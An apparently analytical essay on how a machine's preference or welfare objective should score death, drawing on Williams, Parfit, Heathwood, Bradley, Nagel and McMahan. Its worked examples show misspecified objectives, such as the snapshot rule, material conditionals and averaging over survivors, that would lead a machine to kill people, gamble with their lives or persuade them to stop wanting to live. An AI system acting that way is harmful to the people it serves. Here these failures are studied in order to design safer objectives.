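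A very capable machine could nevertheless satisfy many of its victims' categorical desires. Ana wants her village's school to stay open whether or not she is there to see it, and the machine could kill her and keep the school open. But it couldn't then satisfy desires that require Ana herself, such as her wish to teach her grandson to read or to be alive next year. In the ten-person case, a machine that carried out its victims' projects for them could raise their scores above 0.3, so killing them would reduce preference satisfaction by less.

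Categorical desires may also run out. Williams's title refers to Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman who has been 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her age and character has happened to her, and she is tired of herself. Williams thought the same would happen to any of us who lived too long without changing. He also thought that if we did change, our desires would eventually be too remote from our present ones to give us a reason to look forward to that life. A reply from Pomona College is that new circumstances might keep someone interested even if their character stayed the same. For example, someone who had known Socrates and was still alive today would have had plenty to see. If Williams is right, though, people whose lives a machine extended far enough would eventually have no preference against being killed.

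### The snapshot rule and the lifetime rule

How well Ana's wish to live protects her depends on how the objective treats that wish once she is dead. A snapshot rule scores each moment separately, by how well the world at that moment satisfies the preferences people hold then. A lifetime rule scores every preference a person ever holds by whether what they wanted happens, before or after they die.

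We can define each of the ten people's frustration as 1 minus their satisfaction, so someone with a satisfaction of 0.6 has a frustration of 0.4.

| Score for the ten | Leave them alone | Kill them |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, lifetime rule | 6 | 3 |
| Frustration, lifetime rule | 4 | 7 |
| Satisfaction, snapshot rule after the killing | 6 | 0 |
| Frustration, snapshot rule after the killing | 4 | 0 |

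If the machine's goal is to minimize frustration, the lifetime rule forbids killing the ten, because that would raise frustration from 4 to 7. The snapshot rule requires killing them, because that would lower it from 4 to 0. The snapshot rule doesn't count the killing itself as a frustration, because nobody wants to be alive at a moment when they are dead. Ana's wish to be alive is satisfied until she dies, and after that she no longer has the wish.

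A machine that maximizes satisfaction would spare the ten under either rule, as long as it doesn't replace them. Many designers would want a compromise that subtracts frustration from satisfaction. Leaving the ten alone then scores 2 under both rules, while killing them scores −4 under the lifetime rule and 0 under the snapshot rule. Killing the ten now lowers the score under the snapshot rule, but only because their satisfaction exceeds their frustration. If each of them had a satisfaction of 0.4, leaving them alone would score −2, and killing them would raise the snapshot score to 0.

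Suzanne Uniacke, whom Zuolo quotes, identified this problem in 2002. If the objection to killing is that it prevents preferences from being fulfilled in the future, then a preference's strength counts against extinguishing it only if it would otherwise have been fulfilled. Extinguishing an intense preference that would have gone unmet prevents something bad. On this account, there is more reason to kill a refugee who longs to go home but never will than to kill someone who wants very little and gets it, and that reason grows stronger the more the refugee longs for home.

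The lifetime rule does not make everyone safe either. The table includes only the ten people's own frustration. Suppose instead that the machine minimizes frustration over everyone who ever lives, and the ten would have had eight descendants with a frustration of 0.4 each. Killing the ten adds 3 units of frustration and avoids 3.2, so the machine kills them. Sparing them and preventing the births would reduce frustration further, unless the ten very much wanted children.

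### Can a dead person's wish still go unmet?

The case for the lifetime rule starts from the fact that an event can frustrate a person's preferences without her knowing about it, even if it happens on the other side of the world. It would be odd if the date alone made a difference, so that the closing of a school she wanted to stay open frustrated her wish if it happened the day before her death but not the day after.

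Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, gives an example that many people find less convincing. Billy badly wants the Dodgers to win the World Series, but he dies before spring training ends. That autumn the Dodgers reach the series and lose. The simplest desire theory of welfare treats every frustrated desire as bad for the person who has it, so the theory implies that we can truly say "poor Billy", although he has been dead for months.

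Some philosophers find it incredible that anything could harm Billy after his death. He feels nothing, and it is hard to say when he is worse off, since the harm seems to come either too late for him to suffer it or before the event that causes it. Choo describes several views of when a satisfied desire benefits someone. Concurrentists hold that the desire and its object must overlap in time, which leads to something like the snapshot rule. Others say the benefit comes at the later of the two times, or at both times taken together, a view called fusion. Fusion suits the lifetime rule better, because part of that combined time falls within Billy's life. A defender of posthumous frustration can say that the victim is the living Billy, who spent the spring wanting something that was never going to happen.

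How much the objection matters depends on the kind of objective. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, assumes that in most cases the wrongness of a killing varies with how bad the death is for the victim. A person-affecting objective requires a similar assumption, because it counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone. But a purely preference-based objective ranks histories by whether people's preferences come true. It can rank a history in which Billy's wish fails below one in which it succeeds, and this ranking doesn't depend on when, or even whether, he is harmed. So a designer could agree that the dead cannot be harmed and still choose the lifetime rule.

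A better argument against counting everything people want comes from a case of Derek Parfit's that Heathwood discusses. You meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without your knowing. It seems implausible that this makes your life go better. Heathwood concludes that what is good for you is wanting something while believing that you have it. This handles Parfit's case well, but it would be a dangerous goal for a machine. If Ana goes to bed expecting to wake up, killing her in her sleep adds no frustration of the kind Heathwood counts, because she never wants to live while believing that she won't. The only thing left to count against killing her would be the loss of her later satisfactions.

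Heathwood also argues against counting every past preference. As a teenager, Ellie wants rock music at her fiftieth birthday party, and she keeps wanting it for decades. A month before the party, she realizes she now hates rock and would much prefer easy listening. If the weight of a desire is its average intensity multiplied by how long it lasts, the old desire outweighs the new one and Ellie has a miserable party. Parfit suggested that many desires are conditional on their own persistence, so we can ignore them once they have passed. Heathwood answers that a fanatical teenager might want rock at the party even if she no longer likes it by then, and that her friends should still play easy listening.

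However, Ellie changed her mind and Ana did not, so a designer could let a preference stop counting when its holder gives it up but not when its holder dies. Ellie would then get the music she now wants, and Ana's wish to live would still count against killing her. This rule fits both cases better than the earlier ones.

### Timmerman's objections

Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, rejects the theory that death is bad because, and to the extent that, it thwarts categorical desires. He makes two objections to it and rejects various replies to them. He favours the deprivation account, on which death is bad to the extent that it takes away good life.

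One objection concerns resuscitation. Suppose a woman has died a bad death and a doctor could revive her. According to Timmerman, the theory implies that it isn't bad for her if nobody revives her. This could follow because her death has already thwarted her desires and she now has none left to thwart. The objection succeeds against the snapshot rule, since a machine following that rule would count a dead woman as having no unmet desires, just as the machine in the cryonics case could disregard a frozen woman.

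Under the lifetime rule, leaving her dead is worse, because her wish to finish her book still counts and will come true only if the doctor revives her. This reason no longer applies if nothing she wanted is still possible. Perhaps she lived only to see her daughter's wedding, which took place while she was dead. If revived, she would soon find new things to want and might enjoy thirty more years. A lifetime rule that treats satisfied preferences as good would count those years in favour of reviving her. Singer's debit view would not, because satisfying a new preference can at most cancel the debit created by having it.

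Timmerman also objects that the theory cannot explain why it is sometimes good to prevent people from coming into existence, or from continuing to exist. A child who would live for a year in constant pain and never form a plan would have no categorical desires, so a theory that considers only those gives no reason to prevent that life or end it early. This is a serious gap in an account of when death is bad or good, but a preference-based objective can easily avoid it by counting the child's desire for the pain to stop, even though that desire is conditional. Such an objective must then weigh desires that killing can remove against desires that killing thwarts. For an adult in pain who still wants to finish a novel, either could outweigh the other.

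### Persuading people not to mind dying

Under the rule that suited both Ellie and Ana, a preference stops counting when its holder gives it up, so a clever machine could get people to give up the wish to live and then kill them without breaking the rule. Singer's rule has the same weakness, because it forbids killing only those who prefer to continue living.

Heathwood's case of the billionaire with a complacency pill shows why the persuasion might count against the plan. The billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. A pill will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You would end up with more of your desires satisfied, yet Heathwood suspects that very few people who are content with their lives would even consider the offer. Most of us would presumably also refuse a pill that took away our wish to live. If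 the machine counts the preferences people have before it tries to persuade them, it has a reason not to try to change their wish to live.

That reason is weaker if people welcome the change. Many people would like to be less afraid of death, and Lucretius wrote partly to help them. A machine could begin by offering the same comfort, honestly and at their request, and continue until they had no strong wish to live another year. Each step might suit the preferences they had at the time. To object to this process, the machine would need to care about how preferences change and to distinguish people who were convinced by a good argument from people who were worn down.

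The full lifetime rule is harder to get around, because it keeps counting preferences a person no longer has. Suppose that from age ten to age fifty a woman wants to live, and the machine then persuades her to want to die. If the two desires are equally intense, then under Heathwood's weighting forty years of wanting to live outweigh one year of wanting to die, so the machine may not kill her at fifty-one. But the rule would allow it if the machine made her desire to die more than forty times as intense as her desire to live had been. And if children grow up under the machine's care and never come to want a longer life, the rule has no such desire to count, and only other people's preferences weigh against killing them.

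## What becomes of a preference that depends on its holder existing?

Suppose Ana wants to go swimming when the moon rises. By evening she no longer feels like it, so she stays at home, and nobody has let her down. Parfit called such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". He contrasted them with desires that can still matter after the person who held them has died, such as the desire that somebody else's life go well or that one's estate go to charity.

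A designer might want to give the machine no credit for creating contented people and no blame for the unmet wishes of people long dead. An obvious way to do both is to make the whole objective conditional: satisfy a person's preferences if that person exists. But this condition doesn't specify what score the machine should record when the person doesn't exist.

### Desires that are called off

Parfit's remark raises a puzzle, which Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, explains with the case of Tom, who wants to eat. On the standard view, Tom's desire is satisfied if he eats and frustrated if he doesn't. Suppose he loses his appetite before dinner. The standard view implies that his earlier desire is still satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that both verdicts are wrong,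 and that Tom's desire is cancelled.

On their account, every desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition, which must hold for the desire to count as satisfied or frustrated. The object of Tom's desire is that he eats, and the condition is that he still wants to. They compare such a desire to a conditional bet. If two friends bet on a horse on condition that it rains, and the day stays dry, the bet is off and neither wins or loses.

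It is easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell suggests asking people beforehand. Someone who wants ice cream later will say they don't want it if they no longer feel like it by then, so losing the craving cancels the desire. But someone who wants tea "if there's sugar" probably wants tea with sugar, and having no sugar thwarts that desire rather than cancelling it. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that even an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not leading to a catastrophe such as a billion deaths. Chappell replied that a catastrophe would outweigh the desire without cancelling it, since we would still be sorry that Bob was unhappy. Ben Bradley agreed in the comments.

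The same test, applied to death, separates Williams's two kinds of desire. Ana's death cancels her conditional desires, such as her desire for a good night's sleep, but thwarts her categorical ones, such as her desire to teach her grandson to read. An objective that adds "if she is alive" to all her preferences treats both kinds as conditional, which misdescribes much of what she wants.

Making preferences conditional on their holder being alive weakens the wish to stay alive most. A person's wish to be alive next year becomes a wish to be alive next year if she is alive next year, and killing her cannot frustrate that wish, just as it could not under the snapshot rule.

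### Shaw's reply

Shaw thinks Tom's case gives us no reason to add a third category, because "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that what the person wanted came true. Tom wanted to eat and he ate, so in this sense his desire is satisfied, even though he had lost it by then. It can also mean that the desire came to its normal end, as hunger does when a meal removes it. In that sense Tom's desire is not satisfied, because his hunger had gone before the meal arrived. The two statements seem to conflict only because we use one word for both. (Shaw also distinguishes the truth of what Tom wanted from his state of mind having a true content, but these nearly always go together.)

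A desire can end without being satisfied, as when a pill erases hunger. Wittgenstein made a similar point against Bertrand Russell, arguing that if a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch. Killing someone painlessly ends their hunger much as the pill does, so a machine that did this would not have satisfied the hunger.

Shaw's reply simplifies the task for a designer, since the machine could record each of a dead woman's wishes as fulfilled or unfulfilled. The designer would still need to know which unfulfilled wishes should lower the score. Shaw suggests that Parfit's distinction is really about reasons. Once Ana has stopped wanting to swim, her old desire gives nobody a reason to take her to the lake. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though Alice no longer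 has any desires. Shaw leaves open the question most important to the designer, which is why some past desires go on giving reasons and others don't.

### Four ways to write "if they exist"

"If they exist" can mean "if they ever exist" or "if they are alive at the time". Killing Ana doesn't change the fact that she existed, so under the first meaning her preferences still count, as they do under the lifetime rule. The condition then matters only for people the machine might create. Under the second meaning, killing her makes the condition false. The example below uses the second meaning, but the same arithmetic applies to creating people, with "created" in place of "alive".

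Suppose the machine has two plans for Ana. Plan 1 keeps her alive for certain, with a satisfaction of 0.6. Plan 2 gives her a 10% chance of surviving, with a satisfaction of 0.9 if she does. The table also includes a plan that kills her for certain.

| What the machine maximizes | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Kill her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "if she is alive, her satisfaction is at least 0.8" is true, read as a material conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 |
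| Expected satisfaction given that she is alive | 0.6 | 0.9 | undefined |
| Satisfaction, with her preferences cancelled if she dies | 0.6 | 0.9 or blank | blank |
| Expected satisfaction, with death scored at 0 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |

**The material conditional.** In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. "If Ana is alive, she is satisfied" is therefore equivalent to "it is not the case that Ana is alive and unsatisfied":

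E → S is equivalent to ¬(E ∧ ¬S),

where E stands for her being alive and S for her being satisfied. Her death makes this true whatever she wanted. Plan 2 gets a perfect score because she will either be dead or have a satisfaction of 0.9, which is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would give Plan 1 a perfect score too, but it would not forbid killing her. It would only leave the machine indifferent.

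In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse smothers the patient with a pillow. If the doctor's order was to make the material conditional true, the nurse has carried it out.

Someone who accepts the material reading can reply that every order comes with an unspoken understanding about reasonable ways to obey it. The encyclopedia treats this as a stretch, and gives a case in which no one dies. A head of department agrees to see to it that Fred gives the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended, and then does everything she can to prevent the extension. It is hard to believe that she is doing what he asked, even in an unintended way. The reply would not help a designer much in any case, because nothing forbids the killing unless the machine's objective includes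 that unspoken understanding.

Chappell uses the same equivalence in the debate about creating people to argue that Johann Frick's conditional reasons to make people happy are only reasons to avoid there being unhappy people.

If the machine scores plans by **expected satisfaction given survival**, it averages only over the outcomes in which Ana is alive. Plan 2 scores 0.9, and it would still score 0.9 if her chance of survival were one in a million. Making her survival less likely doesn't lower the score, as long as the chance stays above zero. At zero, the average is undefined.

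The machine can also raise Ana's average satisfaction by choosing when to let her live. Suppose next year is equally likely to be good for her, with a satisfaction of 0.9, or bad, with a satisfaction of 0.3. If the machine leaves her alone, the average is 0.6. If it commits to killing her in a bad year, the average rises to 0.9, because only the cases in which she is alive are counted. If death were scored as 0, the same policy would lower the average from 0.6 to 0.45.

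Some philosophers nevertheless think that expectations of this kind matter morally. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, combine a person's final well-being with her expected well-being conditional on her existence, and argue that we should distribute the combination equally. Voorhoeve, in *Equality for Prospective People*, explains this expected well-being as how good a possible person's prospects would be if they came into existence. The joint article considers only choices that affect who will exist but not how many people will, which rules out improving the average by leaving fewer people alive.

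Critics including Jake Nebel and Toby Handfield deny that it has this importance. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Voorhoeve answers that if we create someone, we should be able to justify that decision to them, and that their prospects at the time of the decision are an essential part of the justification. This is a good reason to care about the prospects of the people we create, but it doesn't support Plan 2, because in nine cases out of ten nobody would be left to hear the justification.

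If Ana's preferences are cancelled when she dies, Plan 2 has a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 90% chance of getting no score. The encyclopedia compares a conditional question to a form that asks, "If you have children, how many children do you have?" Someone without children writes "not applicable", and a machine can't average that with 0.9.

The encyclopedia's account of conditional desire explains why there is no number to put there. Suppose you have entered a competition, and you want a friend to tell Fred straight away if you win. Your desire compares only outcomes in which you win, and ranks those where Fred is told above those where he isn't. It isn't a desire for the material conditional "if I win, Fred is told" to be true, since that would most likely come true by your losing, and you want to win. In the same way, a preference that applies only if Ana is alive compares only outcomes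 in which she is alive, so it implies nothing about how any of them compares with her death.

A commenter on Chappell's post suggests that the gap might be filled if people would rather have a conditional desire satisfied than cancelled. That would favour keeping people alive and satisfied, but it isn't true in general. For example, a woman who wants a painkiller if she has a headache would much rather have no headache. Even if it were true of life and death, the machine could not compare the plans without a value for how much better a satisfaction of 0.6 is than death.

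The designer therefore has to add a rule. The machine could ignore the blank outcomes and average the rest, which gives Plan 2 a score of 0.9, or count each blank as 0, which gives 0.09. It could also leave the plans unranked, but then the objective would not rule out Plan 2, which will probably kill Ana. Chappell thinks the obvious option for a utilitarian is to give cancelled desires no significance, while fulfilled desires have positive value and thwarted ones negative value. If we score Ana's life as satisfaction minus frustration, Plan 1 gets 0.2 and Plan 2 gets 0.08, so the machine keeps her alive. As under the snapshot rule, though, this protects only people whose satisfaction exceeds their frustration, because giving cancelled desires no significance means scoring them 0, which is halfway between complete satisfaction and complete frustration.

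**A fixed score.** The remaining option is to choose a number for death from the start. Hibbard's agent does this, with a score of 0 for the dead. On that setting Plan 1 wins easily, by 0.6 to 0.09. If n is the score for death, Plan 2 is worth

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × n,

which exceeds 0.6 when n is above about 0.57. At 0.5 the machine keeps Ana alive for certain, and at 0.6 it takes the gamble with her life.

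Averaging over survivors also gives death a score, although the designer never specifies one. According to the encyclopedia, some logicians assign a number to a conditional whose condition has failed. Suppose half the balls in a bag are red and 80% of the red ones have black spots. If you pick a ball that isn't red, "if I pick a red ball, it will have a black spot" gets the value 0.8, the probability that a red ball has a black spot. Similarly, we can give Ana's death under Plan 2 the average satisfaction she would have if she survived. The plan's score is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same score the machine gets by ignoring her death. The encyclopedia calls the logicians' method somewhat unprincipled because it averages truth values with probabilities. A worse fault, when the method is used to value lives, is that it assigns Ana a satisfaction of 0.9 even if she dies.

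### How good is it to be alive, given that you are alive?

A designer might hope to find the right number by asking how valuable existence is to those who exist. Decision theorists have studied what this kind of question means, and they disagree about the answer. Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who is not the Ben Bradley of the called-off bet, measures the desirability of B on the supposition that A is true by subtraction. As Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, writes it,

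V(B | A) = V(A and B) − V(A).

Here V is ordinary desirability, the average value of the ways a proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities, with zero set at the average over all possibilities. The desirability of getting wet given that it rains is then the difference that getting wet makes when it rains, and doesn't measure whether rain itself is welcome.

If we replace B with A, the formula becomes V(A) − V(A), which is always zero. So Ana's being alive has zero desirability on the supposition that she is alive, however much she enjoys her life.

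The philosopher James Joyce objects to this. He prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of B on the supposition of A is the full desirability of A and B together. On that measure, supposing that Ana is alive doesn't change the desirability of her being alive.

We can compare the two measures in a small example. Ana has a 50% chance of dying. If she lives, her village's school is equally likely to stay open, giving her a satisfaction of 0.9, or to close, giving her 0.3. The table shows the results when death scores 0 and when it scores 0.8.

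| | Death scores 0 | Death scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all outcomes (the zero of the scale) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| School open, given that she is alive (Bradley) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| School open, given that she is alive (Joyce) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Alive, given that she is alive (Bradley) | 0 | 0 |
| Alive, given that she is alive (Joyce) | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Bradley's figures are the same in both columns because his measure compares one way of being alive with another, so the score for death cancels out. This makes it useful for deciding whether to keep the school open, but not for deciding whether to keep Ana alive. Joyce's measure does give a value to Ana's being alive, but that value is positive in one column and negative in the other, and only the score for death differs between them.

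Bradley accepts that Joyce's measure makes sense, but he finds it odd that Joyce combines it with ordinary conditional probability. The probability of rain given that it rains is 1, but nobody takes this to show that rain was likely. Similarly, the zero in Bradley's formula reflects what we have supposed and doesn't show that Ana's life is worthless. In his earlier paper *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley describes a conditional attitude as the part of your present attitude that comes from considering the possibility that the condition holds, not the attitude you would acquire if you learned that it held.

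Joyce's main argument is that we need his measure to choose between actions. Suppose you are deciding whether to go birdwatching or surfing, and you don't know whether your friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce says you must compare how good the binoculars would be supposing you go birdwatching with how good they would be supposing you go surfing. Bradley replies that you can average the ordinary desirability of each trip's possible outcomes and choose the trip with the higher average. This reply seems right, and it applies to the machine too. To choose between killing Ana and sparing her, the machine needs the value of each outcome, and neither philosopher's conditional measure can supply the value of her death.

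A related mistake is to treat something as unimportant because it is already certain. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance (2015)* points out that if you are almost sure to survive the day, you won't be very excited to learn that you will, but you would be devastated to learn that you won't. Suppose Ana has a 99% chance of surviving with a satisfaction of 0.6, and death scores 0. News of her survival is worth 0.006, while news of her death is worth −0.594. The gap between them is 0.6, and it would be the same if her chance of surviving were 50%. A machine that compares the two outcomes will therefore protect her equally well in both cases. But if it protects her in proportion to how welcome news of her survival would be, it will protect her less the more likely she is to survive.

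Philosophers disagree about whether the value of something should depend on how probable it is. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson argues that the idea that desirability doesn't depend on truth is incompatible with certain assumptions of decision theory, although Joyce accepts a thesis that implies this idea. The dispute doesn't affect the machine's choice in this example, because the gap between the outcomes stays the same.

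### Bradley's formula as a rule for cancelled preferences

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), Bradley also offers a way to compare plans when death cancels preferences. He values the prospect "if f, then h" at V(h | f) multiplied by the probability of f. This fits the idea of a called-off bet well, because the prospect adds nothing if f is false and adds the difference h makes if f is true.

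To apply this to Ana, the machine needs a baseline, b, for how satisfied she would normally be if she were alive. It has to fix b before it considers the plans. Otherwise it would measure Plan 1 against the only level of satisfaction that Plan 1 allows, and the difference would be zero. With b fixed, the plans score as follows:

- Plan 1: 1 × (0.6 − b)
- Plan 2: 0.1 × (0.9 − b)

If b is 0.5, Plan 1 wins by 0.1 to 0.04. If b is 0.6, Plan 2 wins by 0.03 to 0. The change comes at about 0.57, the same point as before, and this is no coincidence. For any chance of survival p and level of satisfaction s,

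p × (s − b) = [p × s + (1 − p) × b] − b.

The expression in square brackets is the expected satisfaction with death scored at b. Subtracting b from every plan's score doesn't change their order, so the machine ranks the plans as if it had scored death at b. If the designer uses an average life as the baseline, the machine will treat death as equal to an average life and will kill anyone who would otherwise do worse than that.

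Bradley's formula belongs to a theory of rational preference in which the desirability of Ana's being alive is a separate quantity, and someone who uses the whole theory would count it. The danger comes from using the conditional part of the theory as a complete objective.

### Choosing the number

If death gets a fixed score n, then killing someone raises the total whenever their satisfaction would otherwise have been below n, leaving aside the effects on everyone else. If n is 0, the machine has a reason to spare anyone who would have any satisfaction at all. Using the material conditional amounts to setting n at the top of the scale, so the machine has no reason to preserve any life, however good.

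The word "if" doesn't determine where on the scale a designer should put n, but a living person's own preferences might. The machine could ask Ana whether she would exchange a certain life at 0.6 for a 10% chance of a life at 0.9 and a 90% chance of death. If she refuses, then n is below about 0.57 for her, and further questions would narrow it down. This method makes good use of her categorical desires, which make death worse for her than a disappointing life. It would work badly for the depressed man who wants nothing from the future, because his answers would put n very high when he most needs protection.

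People who don't exist yet can't say how they would rate never being created, so the designer must choose a score for them. If that score is n, the same as for being dead, creating someone raises the total whenever their satisfaction would be above n. A low n therefore protects the living but also gives the machine a reason to create as many people as it can, while a high n removes both effects. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism treats never existing as equal to a completely satisfied life, so on that view creating people can never raise the total.

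A designer who wants the AI to protect Ana without filling the world with new people could assign two scores, a low one for people who die and a higher one for people who never exist. But after Ana dies, neither she nor a person who was never created has any preferences. Scoring them differently requires some reason to think that Ana loses something by dying that no one loses by never existing.

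## Does the deprivation account of death make killing count against an objective?

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argues in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and evil require awareness, which death removes. Because we never exist at the same time as our own death, he concludes that "death is nothing to us". If he is right, Ana would lose nothing by dying. A machine would then have no reason, for her own sake, to avoid killing her painlessly in her sleep, and a person-affecting objective would give no ground for scoring her death below her never having existed.

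The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument and questions its premise that something can be bad for you only if it is an unpleasant experience or leads to one. A drug that makes a patient unconscious before surgery is good for her because it prevents pain, even if it never gives her any pleasure. If the drug makes her miss a celebration she would have enjoyed, it is bad for her because it prevents something good. Rebello (2019), in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, adds that if nobody is ever better or worse off for dying sooner, nobody has a self-interested reason to prolong their life or cut it short. Even a man facing a year of agony would have no such reason to want an earlier death.

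The best-known modern reply to Epicurus is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, observes that almost everyone would have no preference between immediate death and an immediate coma that ends in death twenty years later. So we object to losing our lives, not to being dead. He then imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, and he doesn't mind his condition. He would get a perfect score under the snapshot rule, but most people would still call this a terrible misfortune for him, because of the person he was and could have been.

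Nagel also gives designers a reason to score death differently from never existing. Beethoven had no children, which may have been sad for him or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. "If there is a loss, someone must suffer it," Nagel writes, and those children never existed. Lucretius argued that we should mind the time after our death no more than the time before our birth. Nagel answers that Ana would have been alive in the years after her death if she hadn't died, whereas anyone born much earlier than Ana would have been someone else.

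### Dying at 40 instead of 80

On the deprivation account,

harm of a death = value of the life the person would have had − value of the life they did have.

Suppose each year of Ana's life is worth her satisfaction minus her frustration, on a scale from −1 to 1. Her first forty years are worth 0.5 each. She dies at 40 but would otherwise have lived to 80.

| What the lost years would have been like | Life to 80 | Life to 40 | Harm of dying at 40 |
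|---|---|---|---|
| Forty good years at 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Thirty good years at 0.5, then ten bad ones at −0.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Forty bad years at −0.25 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

In the last row the harm is negative, so dying at 40 is good for Ana. The formula therefore doesn't count every killing as a harm. A machine that uses it will protect her only if it expects the rest of her life to be good on the whole.

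The objective must also combine the years of a life in the right way. Broome points out in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that a simple total needs a fixed zero, because an extra year improves a life only if it is worth more than zero. If each year were scored only by satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, every extra year would count as an improvement, however miserable. The deprivation account suggests putting the zero at a year whose good and bad things exactly balance. This helps somewhat in choosing the score for death, but someone still has to work out where that point is.

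Broome also describes a theory on which a life is as good as its average year. Suppose Ana's second forty years would be worth 0.4 each instead of 0.5. If we add up the years, she loses 16 by dying at 40. On the average theory she gains, because her average is 0.50 if she dies and 0.45 if she lives. A machine that averaged would have a reason to kill people soon after their best years, even if they had decades of happiness ahead. This result comes from the averaging, since the deprivation formula only subtracts one life's value from another's.

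### When does death harm Ana?

Epicurus's remark leaves a puzzle even for people who reject his view about experience. If death harms Ana, it should harm her at some particular time, but that time is hard to identify.

Some philosophers say death harms a person while she is still alive, because her coming death already thwarts her desires. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, objects with the case of Luna, who has no interest in poetry when she dies but would have discovered it and loved it for years. Her death seems bad partly because she misses this, yet she never had a desire for poetry for it to thwart. Others say the harm comes at the moment of death. But if you catch an infection on Monday and fall ill on Friday, you are worse off on Friday. By the same reasoning, the harm of losing a good year should come during the year the person would have lived.

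Ben Bradley, one of the philosophers who compared conditional desires to called-off bets, accepts this last thought. In *Well-being and death* (2009), he argues that death is bad for its victim at all the times when the victim would have been living well. He compares the world in which Ana dies with the nearest possible world in which she doesn't, both overall and at each time. To make the comparison at times after her death, he assigns her a well-being level of zero.

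Luper (2009), in *Well-being and Death*, finds it hard to accept Bradley's view that the dead have a well-being level of zero. The number 5 has no heat, but that doesn't give it a temperature of zero, and a shoe that feels nothing doesn't have a well-being level of zero. Bradley replies that a dead person, unlike a shoe, is the sort of thing that can fare well or badly. He also describes a man called Kris, who could reasonably be indifferent between being killed at once by a falling anvil and being put in a coma by it for ten years before he dies. Bradley thinks this indifference makes sense only if Kris has the same level of well-being, zero, in both futures. Luper answers that we can say those ten years contain nothing good or bad for Kris, and so add up to zero, without giving him a level of well-being while he is dead.

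Broome thinks that death harms Ana even though there is no time at which it harms her. If an editor cuts the last chapter of a book, the book loses six thousand words, although none of the remaining pages loses any. We find the loss by comparing the whole shorter book with the whole longer one. In the same way, we can compare Ana's whole life with the life she would have had, without matching them year by year.

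The dispute makes little difference to a machine that adds up how well off people are. If it scores each year after Ana's death as zero, it calculates that she is 0.5 worse off in each of forty years, a total loss of 20. Comparing whole lives also gives 20. The machine gets the wrong answer only if it compares year by year and skips the years in which she is dead, because it then finds no loss.

### What would have happened otherwise

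The words "would have had" cause more trouble. Suppose the machine controls two robots, and if the first hadn't killed Ana, the second would have killed her a minute later. In the nearest world where the first robot spares her, she lives for only another minute. Compared with that world, the first robot has done her almost no harm.

Broome's advice on practical decisions avoids this problem. Someone choosing between options doesn't need to know what would have happened otherwise, and can compare how good people's lives would be under each option. One of the machine's options is to use neither robot, and Ana lives to 80 under that one. The comparison has to include everything the machine could do, so the problem would return if a designer let the machine treat part of its own behaviour as fixed.

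What Ana could have had also depends on how powerful the machine is. Nagel compares Keats, who died at 25, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more, but Nagel doubts that this makes Tolstoy's loss small, and he wonders whether a limit that is normal for the species can be a misfortune at all. If a machine could keep Ana alive and well until 800, letting her die at 80 would deprive her of 360 on the scale above, eighteen times what she would have lost by dying at 40 instead of 80. The encyclopedia raises a related worry that comparisons like this seem to imply that not being a genius is a harm. But an objective can rank the longer life higher without settling whether the shorter one is a harm or a misfortune.

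### McMahan's discount

If we measure a death only by the good life it takes away, the worst time to die is just after coming into existence. McMahan rejects this in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, where he finds it implausible that death could be worse for a fetus at 28 weeks than for a teenager. He also criticizes the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures deaths this way and counts lives from birth. Its assumptions imply that saving some number of very premature infants should take priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

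His alternative starts from Parfit's argument about what makes it rational to care about your own future. Suppose surgeons could move each half of your brain into a different body. Two people would wake up, and they couldn't both be you, yet you would have most of what matters in surviving. Parfit concluded that what matters is the relations that normally come with being the same person, rather than identity itself. These relations, such as memories, lasting desires and a continuing character, can be strong or weak.

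As McMahan explains in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly those relations tie the person now to the person who would receive it. By an interest he means a stake, whether or not the person cares about it. If we multiply the two factors, a newborn who would have had eighty years at 0.5 loses 40 before the discount. With a tie of 0.1, that becomes 4. A twenty-year-old who would have had sixty such years, with a tie of 0.8, loses 24. (McMahan gives no numbers for the ties.)

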